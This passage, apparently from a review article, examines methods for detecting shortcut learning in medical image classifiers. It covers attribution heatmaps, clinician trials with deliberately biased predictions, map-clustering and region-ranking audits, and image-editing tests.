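To find the cause of such an error, Bacha and George look at the training images. Their method first asks which training images pushed the network towards or away from its answer. For each training image, it computes the direction in which the weights would have to move to reduce the error on that image, does the same for the test image, and measures how well the two directions agree:

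s = cos(∇L(test image), ∇L(training image))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. A value of s near 1 means that training on one image would help with the other, and a negative value means that it would hurt. The method then computes how s changes with each pixel of the training image. This gives a map of the training image instead of the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their maps marked the square.

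There is less evidence for this remedy than for the problem. In a larger experiment, researchers added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a training set. The maps of training images marked the patch more as the network came to depend on it. But the test images were ships with the patch added, so the cue was present. Only the sheep example tests a missing cue, and there the researchers knew what they were looking for. The method also needs the training images and the network's weights, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

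In medicine, the missing cue matters most when a patient is sent home. For example, a network that relies on chest drains gives a low score to a patient with an untreated collapsed lung. The map may still highlight the lungs, because software usually stretches even faint values to full colour, and the doctor could reasonably conclude that the program examined the lungs and found them normal. Covering parts of the image wouldn't help either, because the score is low due to a drain that isn't in the image. The doctor would have to see the score rise when a drain is added to the same X-ray to learn why the program missed the diagnosis.

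## Studies of clinicians and engineers who were shown the maps

Even an accurate map helps only if the viewer notices the problem and acts on it. Researchers test this by giving clinicians a model's predictions, with or without maps, and counting their correct diagnoses. Nearly all of these experiments used past cases, with predictions that were simulated or came from research models, so the diagnoses didn't affect patients' treatment.

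### A trial with deliberately biased predictions

In 2023, the medical journal *JAMA* published a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to assess written patient cases online. Every patient had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply the body with enough oxygen. The clinicians read the symptoms, the examination and laboratory results, and the chest X-ray, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had contributed. They judged each condition separately because a patient could have more than one.

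The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, describes the order of the trial's nine cases. The first two came without AI and gave the team a baseline. The next six came with a model's score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used a biased one. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone. Neither group knew whether a prediction came from the standard model or the biased one.

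trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, sets out how the team built the bias:

| Biased diagnosis | When the model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient had a body mass index of 30 or more |
| COPD | The team had applied a processing filter to the X-ray |

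Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. Of the three, only the filter is a context shortcut, because it relates to how the image was made, while age and weight are traits of the patient.

Clinicians in the heatmap group saw a Grad-CAM map over the X-ray whenever a score exceeded 50. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two of these maps. The standard model's map marks part of a lung in a patient with pneumonia. The other map comes from a model that the team trained to predict age but presented to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. It marks the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age, in a patient without pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed this patient with pneumonia.

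Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong with the model. The trial was therefore an easier test of the maps than most hospital use would be, since a model that relies partly on a shortcut and partly on the disease would produce more ambiguous maps.

#### What the trial found

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows how far accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

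| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions with maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have. This fits the bias the team built, which could only raise a score.

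When the predictions were biased, clinicians who had maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes zero, so the trial did not show that the maps helped. The data are compatible with a small harm or with a recovery of 7.2 of the 11.3 lost points. A full recovery is implausible. Even at the favourable end of the interval for their change from baseline, clinicians with maps were 4.9 points below where they had started without AI.

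The width of the interval implies a standard error of about (7.2 + 2.7)/3.92 = 2.5 points. With that standard error, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of about 7 points and would usually have missed a benefit of 3 points. The 2.3 points are also an average over three biases, so the maps could have exposed the age bias but been useless for the filter, which is a diffuse cue.

With standard predictions, accuracy was a further 1.5 points higher when clinicians saw maps, but the two intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. The clinicians were also young (median age 34) and were answering a web survey. A doctor at the bedside can order another test, but may have much less time to think about a heatmap.

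#### Hiding the doubtful predictions

If maps don't stop clinicians from following wrong predictions, a hospital could try hiding those predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses but no maps. On judgements where the model's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they could see the predictions. When a message that the model "defers to you" replaced those predictions, accuracy rose but stayed below 62%.

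Clinicians who saw the message also left more patients untreated who needed treatment, although the team had made them confirm that the message didn't mean the patient was healthy. In acute respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment. The experiment made the method look better than it would in a hospital, because the team used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital would need another way to recognise wrong predictions, and a model that relies on a shortcut can make them with high confidence.

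### Maps added to a useful model

The Michigan trial tested whether maps protect clinicians from a bad model. Other researchers have tested whether maps add anything to a model that already helps. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, review 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and rate an experiment by Jin and colleagues among the most reliable. In it, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map:

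| What the neurosurgeons had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The scan alone | 82.5% |
| The scan and the model's prediction | 87.7% |
| The scan, the prediction and a map | 88.5% |

The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the improvement and the map for 0.8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. If every neurosurgeon read every scan, 0.8 points is about 7 of 875 readings. The surgeons sometimes changed their minds after seeing a map, but 31% of those changes were for the worse. The map always came last, so they had also spent more time with each scan by then, which should have favoured the maps if it had any effect.

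Two further experiments in the review make it less likely that inaccurate maps explain the result. In a mammography study with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, the researchers designed the explanations by hand instead of computing them from a model. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. An eye-tracking study found that doctors did not look at explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

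More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. When 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases, they were less accurate with maps of the tumour's location than with the model's prediction alone. They also found the more detailed versions harder to understand.

Only a few studies took place during real patient care. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. According to the review, they did not change their diagnoses. Because the physicians received the predictions and maps together, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

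### How good the evidence is

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, selected from 9,305 records in five databases. Of these, 37 used attribution methods, most commonly Grad-CAM. The median study had 10 clinicians. They rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk.

The reviewers scored each study on five design criteria, then rated every study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk, even if it was well designed. A small study is imprecise but not necessarily biased, so the rating mixes imprecision with bias. Still, a result from three or four volunteers may not apply to other doctors.

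The reviewers also counted the direction of the results in studies that measured an outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Clinicians trust the model | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in the clinic | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
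| Resistance to wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only six studies directly measured the last outcome, which matters most for shortcuts. The two with positive results used alternatives to ordinary heatmaps. One gave 16 clinicians similar past cases to compare, and the other gave 10 clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. In a third study, 10 clinicians followed the model's advice 86% of the time, even in cases the researchers had chosen because the model was wrong.

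The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions are less impressive than they look. The reviewers count the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among them, but report elsewhere that the map contributed almost nothing to it. Some of the other positive results may also reflect the benefit of the model rather than the map. Ratings of understanding and trust are no more reliable. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, many overestimated how well they understood the explanations, and more trust is good only when the model is trustworthy.

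The reviewers conclude that counterfactual images and similar cases work better than heatmaps, but their strongest support is an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. The review also wrongly states that the field has no randomised controlled trials. It omits the Michigan trial, which had almost four times as many participants as the largest study it includes.

### Studies that found a benefit

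Several recent studies report that maps helped clinicians, and their designs explain much of the difference. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without and then with Grad-CAM maps from a research model. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to 1.

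Because the order was fixed, the radiologists' second answers could have benefited from their having already read the images. Unlike Jin's experiment, the study also had no condition in which readers saw the prediction without a map. The team's best models reached about 99% on test images, so a radiologist who used the map only to guess the model's answer and then copied it would have done nearly as well. The collection has about 38 images per patient, so the 912 images may come from far fewer than 912 people. The maps may have been useful, but the result would look much the same if they had provided no benefit beyond the prediction.

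*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with the model will raise their accuracy, so the study can't show whether the explanations were informative or just persuasive. Its researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired performance.

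Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, by contrast used a model that performed badly. They had trained it on about 40,000 X-rays of arms and hands, and it did well on test images from the same collection. But on 21 examinations from an Australian hospital, nine of which showed an abnormality, it was right about only 12, the same number as a program that always answered "normal" would have got right.

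Each of 94 radiographers and students judged three of these examinations, first unaided, then with a heatmap, and later with the model's diagnosis. The feedback improved their accuracy except when the model was wrong and, among students, when the patient had an abnormality. Simple copying would produce this result in a yes-or-no task, because moving towards the model's answer improves accuracy only when that answer is right. The participants' trust in the model fell during the study, so they did notice problems over several cases, but this does not show that they could recognise a wrong answer in a particular case.

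### Expertise and timing

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that measured the gains and losses separately. In the first, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose 12 images for each participant, 10 that their model classified correctly and two that it got wrong. Participants saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a Grad-CAM map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older model that processes both images and text.

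On average, the model raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each form of help. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the model accuracy at which the gains and losses would cancel out if people reacted the same way to a less accurate model.

| What participants saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 12 images | Break-even model accuracy |
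|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The explanations that helped most when the model was right also hurt most when it was wrong. The overall benefit arose because the researchers chose to include ten correct predictions for every two wrong ones. Grad-CAM neither helped nor hurt much compared with showing the prediction alone.

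A shortcut makes this worse because it concentrates a model's errors in certain images. In the Heidelberg test, the approved classifier correctly classified only 46% of harmless moles with ink beside them. If people reacted to that classifier as they did in this experiment, their accuracy on those moles would fall by about 4 points with a Grad-CAM map or a bare prediction, and by about 5 points with a written explanation.

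In the second experiment, which had a harder task, 153 primary care physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions, including rare ones. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the model's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction without an explanation helped them most. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient because, when the model was wrong, written explanations did not mislead them as they had misled the public.

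The difficulty of the task may explain part of that resilience. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, while the lay participants started at almost 70%. Medical training could still explain some of the difference, but the researchers caution that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

In both groups, participants who saw the model's suggestion from the start did worse when the model was wrong than those who made their own diagnosis first. Someone who has already chosen an answer can compare it with the model's, and has reason to look again if the two differ. Software could require a diagnosis before showing the suggestion, without any change to the model or the map, but clinicians would then make two decisions per patient.

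### How engineers look for faults

Engineers, unlike clinicians, can look at hundreds of images, compare classes and inspect the training data. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, studied how people who build vision models use explanations. They first interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would decide whether an image classifier was ready for use and, if it wasn't, what was wrong with it.

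The practitioners usually began with the accuracy for each class, then looked through the data for reasons why a class might be difficult. They used attribution maps to judge whether the model relied on sensible features. Typically, they formed a hypothesis from one image and checked it by hand on others. Some wanted software to do this counting, for example to calculate how often the model used the cactus in images labelled as a gila woodpecker, a desert bird. A few said they would edit the cactus out of an image to see what the model then predicted. None used the automatic fault-finding methods that researchers had published.

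The Delft team built these functions into a program and gave it to 18 practitioners with different levels of experience, along with a model that identifies bird species. Two thirds of them found faults. They combined maps with text, counts and searches in whatever order they chose. Others misread the explanations and settled on the wrong fault because it fitted what they already believed.

The Delft result is encouraging but hard to attribute to the maps. No comparison group searched for the same faults without explanations, the program offered much more than heatmaps, and the participants knew they were supposed to find something wrong. In the test by Adebayo's team, people with heatmaps did not clearly reject the defective models. However, they could only rate what they saw, an important difference from the Delft practitioners, who could search and compare.

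### What explanations are for

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against relying on explanations in medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that an explanation cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. Ghassemi also worked on the dermatology experiments.

Ghassemi and colleagues argue that a doctor needs to know whether a particular prediction is right. A heatmap leaves the doctor to guess what the model responded to in the marked region, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. The explanation is also an approximation that can be wrong, and the doctor can't tell when it is. The researchers therefore want developers to validate a model thoroughly, on data from inside and outside the hospitals where they trained it, before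 anybody relies on explanations. They accept that explanations can roughly describe how a system behaves in general, which may help developers and auditors.

The Michigan trial supports them on decisions about individual patients. An elderly patient with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia, so a high score looks reasonable in any single case. The fault is a pattern across patients, which a clinician who sees only three of them would struggle to recognise. Jabbour recommends careful validation to find biased behaviour before a hospital uses a model.

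Those who defend explanations, including DeGrave's team, reply that validation can also miss shortcuts, as it can with chest drains. An auditor, unlike a doctor, also has many cases, no patient waiting, and the option of editing an image to check a suspicion. This defence is compatible with the position of Ghassemi and colleagues, who object to using explanations as justification but not as a source of hypotheses. The two groups disagree over whether to require explanations. DeGrave's team wanted them before any clinical use, while Ghassemi and colleagues think the effort is better spent on testing.

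Ud Din and colleagues argue instead that heatmaps are the wrong kind of explanation. They think similar cases and opposing arguments work better because they make clinicians compare alternatives rather than look passively at a coloured region. This is plausible, but in the 16-reader study with similar cases, accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80.9%.

An auditor could find the bias in the Michigan trial's pneumonia model without maps, because sorting the model's scores by age would show that every patient over 80 had a high one. Maps might lead an auditor to check age if they highlighted bones in dozens of patients and the auditor knew that bone density declines with age. But age is in every patient's record, and a competent auditor would probably check it anyway.

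The processing filter is harder to check for, because hospital records may not mention it. A map wouldn't help much either, because the cue is diffuse. Maps help an auditor most when the cue is localised and appears in no record, like a metal marker. Even then, the auditor would have to edit the image to confirm the suspicion.

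## Methods that combine many maps or edit the images

An auditor looking for a metal marker on attribution maps has to inspect many of them. Reviewing one map for each of the 9,963 pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photo collection, would take about 28 hours at ten seconds a map. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, call this kind of review laborious and costly. They inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object in that collection and missed a shortcut that a program later found.

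To get around the problem, some researchers use a program to combine the maps for a whole dataset into a summary. Others change the images or the model and measure the effect on the output.

### Clustering the maps

Lapuschkin's Spectral Relevance Analysis first uses LRP to compute an attribution map for every image in one class. It then links each map to the maps most like it and divides the linked maps into groups. The eigenvalues of the matrix that records the links suggest how many clearly separate groups there are. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

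For an older, non-neural-network classifier applied to horse photographs, the program found four groups of maps. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the photographer's tag, which the researchers had already noticed on individual maps. These maps probably split into two groups because the tag's position differs between portrait and landscape photographs.

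The researchers confirmed the tag's effect by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Cutting out the tag hardly affected a neural network trained on the same collection. These edits are much better evidence than the maps, given the false alarms that Clark and colleagues found with LRP.

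The shortcut that the manual review missed was in the neural network's aeroplane class. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the photographs. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. This is a real discovery of something the network uses, because nobody had suspected the padding or could have seen it in the original photographs.

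The padding was easy to group because it was always at the border. Hinns and Martens point out that clustering sorts maps mainly by position, so a watermark that appeared in different places would end up in several groups. A cue spread evenly over the image would have no distinctive position to group by.

Combining maps also doesn't correct errors they all share. Clark and colleagues extracted the pattern that accounted for the most variation across the maps of all their watermarked test images. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every method, even in networks trained without watermarks.

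### Tables of named regions

Hinns and Martens avoid the problem of position by sorting attribution by name, in what they call segment attribution tables. A segmentation program outlines named parts of each image, such as "mane", "hooves" or "watermark". The average attribution of a part is

ā = (1/Z) · Σ A(x, y)

where A(x, y) is the map's value at a pixel and the sum covers the Z pixels of the part. They drop the sign of each average, rank the parts within each image, and average the ranks for each name over all images. A watermark then has a single row in the table, whichever corner it appears in.

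They tested this by adding watermarks to a random corner of some zebra photographs and training networks to tell zebras from horses. The watermark stood out in the tables once at least 15% of the zebra training images had one, while accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. In the most extreme case, a network's accuracy was 50 points lower on images without watermarks because it labelled every unmarked zebra as a horse.

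All the networks in this test received the same watermarked test images, so the watermark's conspicuousness can't explain why its rank rose with the share of watermarked training images. But an auditor with one finished model has no series of networks to compare. The experiment also tested whether the method could confirm the use of a suspected shortcut, since the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of 12 parts in place of "neck".

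A second test used photographs of people climbing, diving or fishing, activities that each usually take place in one kind of setting. In five of six comparisons, the tables ranked rock, water or another part above the person. That pattern should prompt an auditor to look further, although the auditor would have to know that "person" should rank first.

### Comparing a model with a suspected shortcut

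A segmentation program can't outline a cue that people can't see. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, although doctors generally can't identify features that reliably show it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) therefore compare whole rankings of regions. Their method, OSCAR, uses three networks: the audited model, a network trained to recognise the suspected attribute, and a balanced model trained for the original task on data in which the attribute does not predict the label.

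The program divides every test image into the same regions, averages the attribution in each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. It then takes each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.

The following scores are invented to illustrate the calculation. The audited model detects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, and the suspected shortcut is the patient's sex. Ranks are in brackets.

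| Region | Audited model | Sex model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower lungs | 0.32 (1) | 0.18 (3) | 0.40 (1) |
| Breast shadow | 0.27 (2) | 0.41 (1) | 0.12 (4) |
| Upper lungs | 0.19 (3) | 0.22 (2) | 0.17 (3) |
| Heart | 0.14 (4) | 0.12 (4) | 0.24 (2) |
| Image border | 0.08 (5) | 0.07 (5) | 0.07 (5) |

For n regions whose ranks differ by d, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

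The ranks of the audited model and the sex model differ by 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so Σd² = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The same formula gives 0.60 for the audited and balanced models and 0.10 for the sex and balanced models. Some agreement between the audited and sex models could arise because any chest X-ray model uses the lungs. OSCAR removes the part that the balanced model explains by computing a partial correlation:

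(0.70 − 0.60 × 0.10) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.10²)) = 0.80

The partial correlation is a sum with one term per region, so the program can map where the agreement comes from. Here the breast shadow contributes about half of the total and the heart about a quarter. The audited model and the sex model both rank the heart low, but it contributes because both rank it lower than the balanced model does. A reader who sees the heart highlighted on this map could easily conclude, wrongly, that the audited model relied on it.

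Five regions are far too few to test significance, because 28 of their 120 possible orderings (23%) would give a correlation of at least 0.70, positive or negative. The researchers used finer divisions, with 64 or 256 regions in some runs, and tested significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times. Their maps came from Grad-CAM, whose grid often has only 49 cells, so neighbouring regions share much of their information. Shuffling treats the regions as independent, which probably makes the results look more significant than they are.

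#### Results on faces and X-rays

In the chest X-ray experiment, nearly all the women in the audited model's training images had an effusion and almost none of the men did. The partial correlation with the sex model was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the regions. It fell towards zero as the researchers added women without effusions and men with effusions. In a similar experiment on hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, the correlation fell below zero.

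Achara and colleagues suggest that a fall below zero indicates a localised cue, while a fall to zero indicates a diffuse one. This fits the idea that gender shows in particular parts of a face, while breast tissue casts a shadow across much of an X-ray. However, the suggestion rests on two image collections, and the value for one of the X-ray networks also fell slightly below zero.

Comparing each model with a balanced one partly answers Clark's objection. If a region is bright only because it is conspicuous, it should also be bright in the balanced model's maps, and the partial correlation would discount it.

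The team also tried to correct the audited models without retraining them. Just before the last layer, they reduced the influence of regions that followed the attribute model's ranking and increased the influence of those that followed the balanced model's. The table shows accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups formed by label and sex or gender. For comparison, the last column shows this accuracy when the team applied the same correction at shuffled positions.

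| Images and network | Before | After correction | With shuffled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The correction worked well for one network on faces and hardly at all on X-rays. Effusions do not appear in one fixed place, so a single map for the whole dataset can't direct the model to them. The method also assumes that the images line up, as cropped faces and chest X-rays roughly do.

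### Several shortcut patterns in one dataset

A single ranking for a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues use the same three networks but compute the partial correlation separately for each image. They make two maps per image, one of the regions that agree with the attribute model and one of the regions that agree with the balanced model. A program then sorts the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, and an image can belong partly to several.

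The experiments used five image collections: faces, chest X-rays, birds on land or water, tissue samples from different medical centres, and skin lesions from two sources. On chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns lay around the breast shadow or below the lungs, and the images that best fitted a pattern ranged from all female to all male, depending on the pattern. On faces, nine of the ten best examples of one pattern were male and eight were blond, and the model got nine of the ten wrong.

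A reviewer can use the patterns to find likely errors. The team measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test images, then used these rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained much more than 20% of the errors, the share expected by chance.

They also extended the correction method by adjusting the networks' internal features up to five times and recomputing the maps each time. The next table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups for a vision transformer, a common type of image network, with the balanced model in the last column.

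| Images | Suspected attribute | Gap before | Gap after five corrections | Gap of the balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Gender | 23.7 points | 13.9 points | 7 points |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 36.9 points | 16.6 points | 10 points |
| Birds | Background | 41.6 points | 23.9 points | 6 points |
| Tissue samples | Medical centre | 31.6 points | 25.0 points | 11 points |
| Skin lesions | Image source | 38.2 points | 31.7 points | 14 points |

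The correction narrowed every gap, and overall accuracy changed little or rose. It helped least with tissue samples and skin lesions, where staining, colour calibration and resolution can reveal the source throughout the image. But the balanced model had a smaller gap than the corrected one in all five cases, and the method requires a balanced model. Using the balanced model itself would therefore usually be better.

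The "discovery" in the paper's title refers only to where a shortcut appears. Someone still has to name the attribute and label each training image for it. The researchers also created the strong bias in every dataset themselves, so they knew there was a shortcut to find.

### Hiding the organ

An auditor can also skip the maps and hide the part of the image that a doctor would need. If a model still gives good answers, it must be using something else. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection, using five versions of each image: the complete X-ray, one without the lungs, one without a rectangle containing the lungs, one with only the lungs, and one with only the rectangle. The rectangles matter because blacking out only the lungs leaves their outline visible.

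Networks trained and tested on X-rays without the rectangle had an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. For pneumonia, a simple formula using only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so the networks used more than these three facts.

That result shows that the rest of the image contains usable cues. To test whether an ordinary network relies on them, the team gave the altered images to networks trained on complete X-rays. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. Part of the difference may arise because the networks were not trained on images of lungs against a black background. Some conditions also leave signs outside the lungs. For example, an enlarged heart remains visible when only the lungs are removed.

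The team gave a radiology resident 75 images, some complete and some altered, to check how much a doctor could still see. In the versions without the lungs or the rectangle, the resident found 2 of 35 conditions, one of them an enlarged heart. The test had only one reader, who didn't know the direction of the beam, but the contrast with the networks is large.

The same test on eye photographs gave a reassuring but incomplete result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58 or lower, while those given only the disc reached 0.78. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network had evidently learned to use the size of the disc, which varies between populations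 and is not a sign of glaucoma on its own.

Hiding regions therefore can't expose a shortcut that lies inside the relevant region, and an attribution map has the same weakness. The SHAP maps that Sourget and colleagues computed highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would hope. On the chest X-rays, the maps did reveal that a network used pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart. Other maps highlighted the edge of the image for no reason the researchers could identify.

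### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Blacking out the lungs produces an image that no hospital would take, but image generators can make subtler changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines a public chest X-ray generator with a public image-editing model. The user supplies an X-ray and a short text such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). The program adds some noise to the X-ray, then removes it in steps guided by the text, so most of the patient's anatomy remains.

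Two readers with radiology training judged 800 edited images, 400 each, without knowing the text prompts. They considered 93% realistic. Six of the eight requested conditions appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them, and the team dropped the other two, which were less reliable. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the 93% figure may be too high.

Cooke's team then added signs of disease to X-rays with no reported disease and gave the edited images to four public research models. If a model recognises each disease by its own signs, adding a lung mass should not raise its score for a hernia. In all four models, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. In Google's ElixrB, adding other diseases raised predictions for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentiles. The models seem to have learned, in part, that sick patients tend to have several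 diseases.

However, the edits sometimes changed more than the requested condition. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other requested conditions, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart on these images may therefore have been right. The marker swap in the COVID-19 audit was much cruder, but it changed only the marker.

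#### Training with the edited images

To correct the shortcut, the researchers trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH collection and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUCs with those of a public model trained only on real NIH images. PadChest, a Spanish collection, was the external test set.

| Condition | NIH, real images only | NIH, with synthetic images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with synthetic images |
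|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

For conditions other than hernia, the improvement at the outside hospital is 0.03 or less. Other researchers trained the comparison model on a different selection of NIH patients, so the synthetic images are not the only difference between the two models. On PadChest, a model trained on several large collections of real X-rays still did better on every condition except hernia.

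The new model responded much less to the added diseases. But because each edit had added only one disease, the model now tended to underestimate one condition when another was present, as often happens in real patients.

### Varying how much a model encodes an attribute

Age is harder to edit than a marker, and it may be a legitimate clue because many diseases become more common with age. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) changes the model instead of the image. It adds a second output that predicts the patient's age and multiplies that output's training signal by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes the network to discard it. Using 25 factors with five random starts each gives 125 versions of the model.

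For each version, they attach a simple age predictor to the finished network and measure its average error. A larger error means that the network encodes age less. They also measure unfairness, which is how much sensitivity and false alarms change with the patient's age. If unfairness falls as the age error rises (a negative correlation), the network was probably using age as a shortcut.

| Task and training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
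|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Pleural effusion, bias added | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Pleural effusion, ages balanced | About 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne in skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The method distinguishes models that misuse age from those that only encode it. Among effusion models that predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. Testing only whether a network encodes age would not have separated these models. Similarly, the balanced X-ray model in the OSCAR study revealed patients' sex almost as clearly as the biased one.

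Brown and colleagues conclude that the acne model is unfair to older patients for some reason other than a shortcut. That is possible, since acne may look different in older people or be rare in their photographs. But the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data. The size of the effect is a better guide than the p-value, which depends on how many versions the researchers choose to train. With 500 versions instead of 125, a correlation of −0.18 would be clearly significant.

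Discarding age information roughly halved the unfairness of the models trained on biased data and slightly lowered their AUC. Balancing the ages in the training data worked better without lowering the AUC, which was 0.883 against 0.882 for the original data. In a separate test on race and enlarged hearts, some versions were fairer than the original model and just as accurate.

### What an outside auditor could use

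The methods differ in what somebody has to know before starting and in how much access they require:

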